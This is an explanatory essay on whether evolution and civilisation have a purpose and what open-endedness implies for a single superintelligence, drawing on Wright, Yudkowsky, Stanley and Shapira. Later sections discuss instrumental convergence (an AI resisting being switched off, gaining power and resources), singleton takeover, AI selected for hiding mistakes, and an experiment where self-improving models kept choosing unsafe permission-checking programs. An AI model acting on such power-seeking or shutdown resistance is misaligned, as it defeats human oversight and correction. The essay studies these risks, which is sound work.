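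But Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people might fail to stop the process. Companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. Governments have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could reduce that need. Laws against harmful competition may therefore become harder to pass just when people need them most. A law that binds only one country's firms would also not be enough if the pressure came from abroad. The argument is most useful as a warning about what happens if nobody coordinates, and its main weakness is that Kulveit and colleagues assume too quickly that coordination would fail.

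### Wright's case for a direction and a purpose

In his book *Nonzero*, the writer Robert Wright argues that both evolution and human history tend towards larger and more complex forms of cooperation. Cells joined to form bodies, and some animals formed societies. People went from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, ancient states and a world economy. He thinks the driving force is the *non-zero-sum game*, in which both sides can gain or both can lose. Two villages that trade fish for grain can both eat better, and technologies such as ships and writing let people make such deals over longer distances.

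Wright (2016), in *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, suggests that evolution as a whole may have a purpose. He compares life on Earth to a squirrel, whose parts work together to keep it alive and which develops from an egg towards greater complexity and division of labour. Wright sees both features in the living world as a whole. Plants supply animals with oxygen, animals supply plants with carbon dioxide, and, in his view, people linked by the internet are beginning to resemble a brain for the planet. Natural selection shaped the squirrel's egg to develop as it does, and Wright suggests that something may also have shaped the first living things to develop into a biosphere.

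Evolution does not need a god or any break in the laws of physics to have a purpose. In an interview with Shapira, published as *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, Wright calls himself an agnostic and says that evolution could be entirely mechanical and still have a purpose, as a car does. Extraterrestrials might have set it up, or universes might reproduce and undergo a selection of their own. He admits that the evidence of purpose is much weaker for evolution than for squirrels.

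Other writers doubt that there is any purpose. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Michael Shermer and Robert Wright on evolution and “purpose”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017), sees no value in discussing a purpose without empirical evidence for it. Dennett, in a reply to Wright published by Beliefnet, says that the universe as a whole has no purpose, though evolution produces smaller processes within it that have something like one.

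Direction and purpose are separate questions. Life has clearly become more complex in some ways, since the Earth once had only single cells. But lineages that start near a lower limit will spread upwards without any push, as the model of body size showed, and most living things are still single cells. Human history fits Wright's argument better, because there is some evidence of a push. Trade rewards cooperation, and war has forced many small societies to join larger ones. However, non-zero-sum games offer only a chance of gain, and in an arms race, which is also non-zero-sum, both sides lose. Wright does not think success is guaranteed either, and told Shapira in 2026 that he found it disturbingly likely that AI would make the world dystopian within about eight years.

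### Whether internal conflict rules out a purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *An Alien God* that nature has no single purpose because it is so often in conflict with itself. Foxes seem designed to catch rabbits, which seem designed to escape them. An engineer would not build a toaster with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. He concludes that there are as many separate "evolutions" as there are breeding populations, since genes spread only within their own population and nothing compares rabbit genes with fox genes. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that even within one species, organisms need not want what selection favours. Selection favoured whatever spread human genes, but it produced people who want sugar, music and sex with birth control.

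In a conversation with Wright, which Wright reissued as *Golden Oldie [2010]: AI, Evolution, and the Singularity* (2023), Yudkowsky made a point about internal conflict that is a strong objection to treating the living world as one agent. An agent that wanted rabbits to escape could just make slower foxes. The living world fails the test of unity of purpose that Okasha applies to organisms, and by a much wider margin than the fruit fly does.

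The objection is weaker against a purpose that comes from outside, because people often set up conflicts deliberately. A court gives each side its own lawyer, and a chess organiser sets players against each other. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. If someone had wanted fast animals, having foxes chase rabbits would be a reasonable way to get them. The toaster shows only that some designers avoid conflict between the parts.

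Wright would still need some sign of an organiser, like the food hall manager's search for another noodle stall. Nobody has found anything that intervenes when evolution fails to produce cooperation or intelligence. We also have evidence about squirrels that we can't get about the biosphere. Biologists have seen countless eggs develop, can disturb some and watch them recover, and know the parents that produced them. But they have seen only one biosphere, from the inside, and know nothing about any parents it might have had.

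His idea of a planetary brain is easier to test, because it concerns what people might do in future. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, a world that behaved like a single agent would pool its money and rockets to deflect it. If one country's attempt failed, others would take over. At present, some countries might cooperate like this while others argued about who should pay.

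## What these cases imply about a single powerful AI

An AI that controlled all the rockets on Earth could deflect an asteroid without anyone arguing about who should pay. Many people who worry about AI expect something like this, a *superintelligence* (an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking) that pursues one goal and that nobody can stop. Stanley thinks they are preparing for the wrong thing, and he explained why to Shapira in Doom Debates' *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025).

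### Stanley's argument

His argument has four steps:

1. Evolution and civilisation are the most creative processes we know.
2. Neither has a destination.
3. Prolific creativity is the most distinctive feature of human intelligence, so a superintelligence must have it too.
4. A superintelligence will therefore be open-ended. It will follow what it finds interesting and will not organise itself around fixed goals.

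Stanley does not conclude that such an AI would be safe. He calls open-endedness a different kind of danger, which people miss when they think only about goals. He declined to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but said it was above zero and that the risk was a big reason he was not working on AI at the time. He has since returned to AI. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) reports that he began building a research team there in 2025.

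The first step is plausible, but it rests on only two cases, and they are not independent, because evolution produced the people who built civilisation. We also can't compare them with a unified planner, because none has had a whole planet and billions of years to work with, so we don't know how much one would invent.

The second step is right if it means that nobody has found a final result that either process is heading for. But Stanley wants to draw a conclusion about an agent's goals, and the variety of species and inventions doesn't support one. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose variety like ours had a 10% chance of arising if one planner had steered everything towards a narrow goal, and a 95% chance if there was no planner, whether or not the organisms and people had goals of their own. Then the variety is 9.5 times as likely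 without the planner, which is good evidence against such a planner. But it doesn't help us decide whether the organisms and people had goals, because it is equally likely either way.

A single AI in charge of everything would remove some of the usual causes of variety, because it would be a unified planner with no rivals whose preferences it had to consider. Niches would remain, since even a planner that wanted only electricity would build different power stations in a desert and on a windy coast.

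### From a population to one agent

The third step applies a claim about a population to an individual, which is risky. English gains many new words every year, but most of its speakers never invent one that catches on. Civilisation may likewise owe its creativity to millions of people disagreeing about what is worth trying.

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) answer this in *Open-endedness* by pointing out that individual people also invent new problems for themselves, make art for its own sake and follow ideas that branch in many directions over a lifetime. They think one neural network could conceivably be open-ended too, but add that a network of millions of brains achieves far more than any one brain can.

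Their best example of open-endedness in nature also involves more than one kind of organism. Trees were a new way to survive, and once they existed, giraffes could survive by eating them. The conditions Soros and Stanley had earlier proposed for a highly open-ended system describe populations. For example, individuals must meet some demanding standard before they can reproduce, and new individuals must create new ways of meeting it, but a lone AI has no other individuals to create them.

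A single powerful AI could create its own opponents, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. But if an agent can run an open-ended search inside itself, it can also run that search for a purpose, so the search doesn't show that the agent has no goal. A drug company, for example, can hire curious chemists and let them follow their interests because it wants new drugs to sell.

Stanley's team works in a similar setting. According to Lila Sciences, the team has room for speculative research, while the company applies its methods to problems such as new RNA medicines. One member, David D'Ambrosio, says a concrete goal helps focus the research. Another, Thomas Sheppard, once worked for a firm that made industrial diamonds. He kept analysing a batch he was supposed to throw away, and it turned out to be just what the firm needed. A strict quality test would have discarded this stepping stone,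 but the firm had wanted better diamonds all along.

Stanley could reply that agents with goals will always be worse at exploring, and will lose to agents without goals. If that were true, an agent with a goal would have a reason to copy the better method, though doing so might change the agent so much that the goal no longer guided it. The experiments with novelty search don't settle this, because the search it beat in the mazes rewarded robots for being close to the finish and couldn't plan a route that led away from the finish before coming back.

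### Building a computer in 1844

Stanley and Shapira disagreed most sharply about foresight. They imagined people trying to build a computer in 1844, about a century before ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Stanley thinks these people would have failed because they would have had no reason to do the experiments that led to the vacuum tube. Shapira thinks they would have failed only because they were not clever enough. He believes a superintelligence in the early nineteenth century could have skipped the vacuum tube and built a modern computer at the first attempt.

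Charles Babbage began designing a general-purpose computer made of gears in the 1830s, but he never finished building it. In 1941 Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer from telephone relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. Samuel Morse was using simple relays in his telegraph in 1844. Vacuum tubes made computers much faster, but computers could be built without them.

These cases suggest that some steps are easier to skip by reasoning than others. People in 1844 had switches but did not know that circuits of switches could carry out logic, and a clever enough thinker might have worked that out by reasoning alone. The modern computer also depends on how electrons behave in very pure crystals. Nobody in 1844 knew that electrons existed, and even a superintelligence would have needed some experiments to discover them, though perhaps far fewer than physicists did.

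Stanley accepts that an AI's hypotheses would be better than ours, but says that it would still have to test them, and that nobody can foresee what leads to what until they are already close. If an agent predicts each step correctly with probability $p < 1$, and the steps are independent, it foresees a whole route of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, which falls as the route gets longer.

| Chance of predicting each step | Foresees 5 steps | Foresees 20 steps | Average attempts for 20 steps if it tests each one |
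|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million | 40 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 22 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 20 |

Shapira is right that a modest improvement in judgement can make a much longer plan possible, though any error rate eventually defeats a long enough plan, as Stanley argues. But an agent with a distant goal doesn't have to foresee the whole route if it can test each step and try again after a failure. The last column shows that even an agent that is wrong half the time then needs only about 40 attempts, so needing experiments doesn't stop an agent from having a goal.

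The calculation assumes that the agent can recognise a successful step, which is often the hard part. Someone who wanted a computer might have looked at a vacuum tube and seen only an odd kind of lamp. Stanley's argument is strongest for steps like this, whose value is hard to recognise.

He also accepts that setting an objective works when the necessary steps are within reach, and calls such objectives modest. But what counts as modest must depend on who is trying. An objective that is hopelessly ambitious for us might be modest for a superintelligence, which could do great harm without foreseeing a century of technology.

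### Why different goals can lead to the same means

The usual argument that a powerful AI would be dangerous relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. As Boudry and Friederich summarise it in *The Selfish Machine?*, staying in operation, improving oneself and gaining power and resources all help with a wide variety of goals, so advanced AI systems may seek them even if nobody intended it. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both fail if somebody switched them off.

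Suppose an AI can bring about any one of nine outcomes if it keeps running, but only one if it stops. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to keep running. With $n$ outcomes available to a running AI, the chance is $n/(n+1)$.

This argument depends on the assumption that we know nothing about the AI's goal. Designers don't pick goals at random, and they could try to build an AI whose goals include stopping when they tell it to. Steve Omohundro, an early proponent of the argument, made an exception for AI systems that people deliberately build to behave differently.

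When Shapira asked Stanley about instrumental convergence, he said he didn't think it would apply to a superintelligence. He believes people wrongly assume that a superintelligence would converge on goal-directed behaviour. But their views may predict more similar behaviour than this suggests, because an agent pursuing a goal would have reasons to explore, and one that mainly explores would still have reasons to want power.

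A prospector who wants only gold can choose between two valleys. One reliably yields 10 ounces a season. The other, which nobody has searched, is equally likely to yield 16 ounces every season or nothing. The unsearched valley yields only 8 ounces a season on average, but if she tries it first, she can stay if it has gold and move to the other if it doesn't.

| Seasons available | Gold from the known valley | Average gold if she tries the unknown valley first |
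|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 125 |

A prospector with two or more seasons left should explore, even though she has no interest in novelty itself. A superintelligence with a fixed goal and a long future would have the same reason to investigate strange things, so we couldn't conclude from its curiosity that it had no goal. We could learn more from what it did when new knowledge could no longer help. In her last season, the prospector would go to the better of the two valleys she knew, while someone who loved exploring might try a third.

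An AI that explores can't discover anything after somebody switches it off, and it may need a great deal of equipment. Stanley gave the example of a superintelligence that wanted half of all available resources for an enormous particle accelerator. Stanley and colleagues also describe a program in which mazes and maze-solving robots evolve together, each making the other more complicated. They speculate that after a billion years it might produce mazes the size of the solar system, if it had enough computing power.

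### Whether many interests prevent extreme action

Stanley and Shapira discussed a superintelligence that became interested in going to Pluto. Shapira suggested that it might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley replied that it would have many other interests, and that such extreme action would make it give up too many chances to pursue them. He sees this as a difference between interests and goals.

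This is a good reason for it not to spend everything on Pluto. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources and ten interests, and the value it gets from each interest is the square root of the resources it spends on that interest. Spending all 100 units on one interest gives it a value of 10, while spending 10 units on each gives it about 32 in total.

But by the same sum, the agent gains from acquiring more. With 200 units spread evenly, the value rises to about 45, and every one of its interests benefits. Having many interests therefore discourages an agent from spending everything in one place, but not from taking as much as it can.

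The reply is stronger if the AI is interested in people, since harming them would then damage something that interests it. But that interest might not protect us very well, because biologists are extremely interested in mice and still sometimes harm them in experiments.

### Someone trying, or selection

Shapira's fears do not depend on there being only one AI. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) claims that superintelligence is coming soon, that we won't manage to *align* the first superintelligent systems (get them to pursue what we intend), and that the outcome would be lethal even if we did. The last claim, like the argument about gradual disempowerment, concerns the situation that powerful AI systems create together.

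In *Intelligence or Evolution?*, Ramana Kumar asks whether future outcomes will be better explained by someone trying to produce them or by selective forces that favoured them without anyone trying. Kumar notes that things often happen because people want them to, and that human intelligence has changed the planet a great deal. But selection already explains a lot about which creatures and ideas are common today. It would remain the better explanation only if many agents with similar abilities and different goals continued to exist. That requires that no AI becomes far more capable than the others, and that the long trend towards larger cooperating units, from cells to firms and states, has a limit.

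In the discussion of Kumar's post, one commenter argues that evolution would end among superintelligences because they would copy their goals without error. Copying this accurately would take few resources. If each stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and a machine keeps three independent copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a digit being wrong falls to about three in a trillion. Another commenter replies that accurate copying doesn't keep a goal stable when the agent's reasoning changes. That seems right, because a much cleverer agent could interpret a perfectly copied instruction, such as "be fair", differently.

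The two explanations can also be hard to tell apart after the event. If some people wanted a law, others opposed it and it passed, we could say that its supporters brought it about or that circumstances selected the winning side. Another commenter suggests that the outcome would look more like the work of intelligence if the same group anticipated its opponents and kept getting whatever it wanted. This applies the test of disturbance again, with the opponents' actions as the disturbance.

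Selection among AI systems need not favour the most ruthless. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it would, because AI systems vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are too weak to support his conclusion. People choose which AI systems to copy and can foresee some of the results. They can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow an improvement from a competitor, while natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domestic animals, which people have often bred for docility. But they agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems very dangerous if the systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

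The comparison with domestic animals is reassuring only about traits that the breeder can see. A farmer notices an aggressive bull, but a company that selects AI systems for pleasing its customers may not notice that it is also selecting for skill at hiding mistakes.

### Whether a single agent could last

Other critics doubt that one agent could stay in control at all. An essay in Palladium magazine makes this case against the idea of a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agent that determines the whole future.

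The essay argues that an agent's values stop fitting the world as the agent changes it. Americans in the eighteenth century had a fairly clear idea of liberty, and the success of that idea helped create a society in which its meaning is much less clear. The essay also predicts that a singleton would face internal conflict, because it would need specialised parts that would compete for resources as armies, ministries and cities do. With no outside enemy, these parts would have little reason to cooperate.

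The comparison with ministries may mislead, because officials have careers of their own, while the parts of an AI could be copies with the same goal that can inspect one another. That would remove one source of conflict, but a group can be incoherent even when its members have good intentions. The three judges in the discursive dilemma were all honest and consistent, yet their majority views contradicted one another.

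The essay's remaining argument comes from mathematics. An AI that plans to replace itself with a better version might want a guarantee that whatever the new version proves is true. *Löb's theorem* limits such guarantees. It concerns any formal system $T$ that includes basic arithmetic:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\mathrm{Prov}(P) \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

Here $T \vdash P$ means that $T$ proves the statement $P$, and $\mathrm{Prov}(P)$ is the statement that $T$ can prove $P$. If $T$ could prove that whatever it proves is true, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent AI that reasons within $T$ cannot prove that a successor using the same system will never prove anything false.

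Agents can manage without the kind of certainty that the theorem rules out. Mathematicians rely on arithmetic every day although arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and airlines fly safely with engines that nobody has proved perfect. The theorem makes a singleton with a mathematical guarantee of stability less likely, but it has little bearing on whether a singleton could be very reliable.

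Even if every singleton must eventually fall apart, that may happen too late to help us. Rome destroyed Carthage long before its own power ended. The essay also accepts that the future may have no place for human beings as they are now.

### Creativity and control

If a superintelligence were open-ended, as Stanley expects, people would need to keep it safe without relying on a fixed goal. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examines why this is difficult. It distinguishes between what the designer wants (the *ideal objective*), what the search rewards (*explicit incentives*) and what the resulting agents pursue (*agent incentives*).

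Designers of an ordinary search usually translate what they want directly into a reward, but in an open-ended search the reward is often only a guess about which conditions might produce what they want. Ecoffet and colleagues ask us to imagine that someone had set up evolution to produce a beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive would be to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that aim. Yet the people evolution produced want many things besides survival and reproduction, as Yudkowsky also observed.

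A safety researcher would normally worry about this gap between what evolution rewards and what people want, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it allowed much of what we value, including justice, art and deep thought. A population devoted only to reproduction would have had no time for these. They therefore see a conflict between open-ended search and the usual aim of keeping an AI's goals close to what its designers specify. However, the gap looks fortunate to us because we are the ones whose wants diverged from what evolution rewards. If our AI systems came to want things other than what we rewarded, they might value the result as much as we value ours, and we might have no part in it.

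People have had mixed results steering evolution. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest practising on small, harmless systems. Researchers could run one search for a while, copy it and see how far the copies diverge. They could also test whether a search can fill certain cells of a MAP-Elites grid without ever producing a good solution for a forbidden cell.

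The definition by Hughes and colleagues requires an open-ended system to keep producing surprises. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) infer from this that nobody can be sure in advance whether such a system's later products will be safe. They also warn that tests go out of date as a system's goals change, and that individually harmless parts may do harm together.

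A system that keeps surprising us is not necessarily dangerous, because some limits on it may still hold. A spectator cannot predict a chess champion's next move but can be sure that it will be legal. However, the system may also find ways around those limits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such surprises as a general feature of complex learning systems, whereas earlier work had concentrated on evolutionary algorithms. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) raises a related worry that the ability of AI systems to extend their own standards of evaluation would make them both open-ended and hard to constrain.

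A recent experiment gives some grounds for optimism. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that must check permission before acting. Some of the rewritten programs reused an earlier permission to save effort. They passed every test until the researchers introduced a new kind of permission, which somebody else could withdraw without the program detecting it. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of that program's old test scores, although the archive contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores, the system chose programs that were safe on the original tests in all 48 histories, though three failed on new combinations of events.

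In another part of the study, the researchers varied which programs had to pass the new tests. They counted unsafe programs among 432 choices of what to edit next and 432 choices of what to run.

| Programs that had to pass the new tests | Unsafe programs chosen for editing | Unsafe programs chosen to run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47 | 132 |
| Only those chosen for editing | 0 | 132 |
| Only those chosen to run | 46 | 0 |
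| Both | 0 | 0 |

The third row matters most for the conflict between creativity and control. The system could keep building on flawed programs, consistent with the stepping-stone argument, while running only programs that passed the current tests. A search can therefore explore candidates that it isn't allowed to use. But these programs were small, the rule about what was allowed was clear, and editing an unsafe program harmed nobody. Keeping exploration separate from use would be much harder if exploring meant growing a virus or training an AI that might escape.

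Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) reports Edward Hughes' view that open-ended AI may be safer inside human culture and institutions, which already shape each new generation of children. But the comparison may not hold for a powerful AI, because children start out weaker than their parents, take years to grow up and can't copy themselves.

When Shapira pressed him for a policy, Stanley also tentatively proposed that people should have to approve a superintelligence's major decisions, probably for ever. They would at least notice a request to build an accelerator with half the world's resources. But Stanley also holds that nobody can foresee what a discovery will lead to, and that includes the people giving approval. A nineteenth-century committee, for example, would probably have approved the vacuum tube without much discussion.
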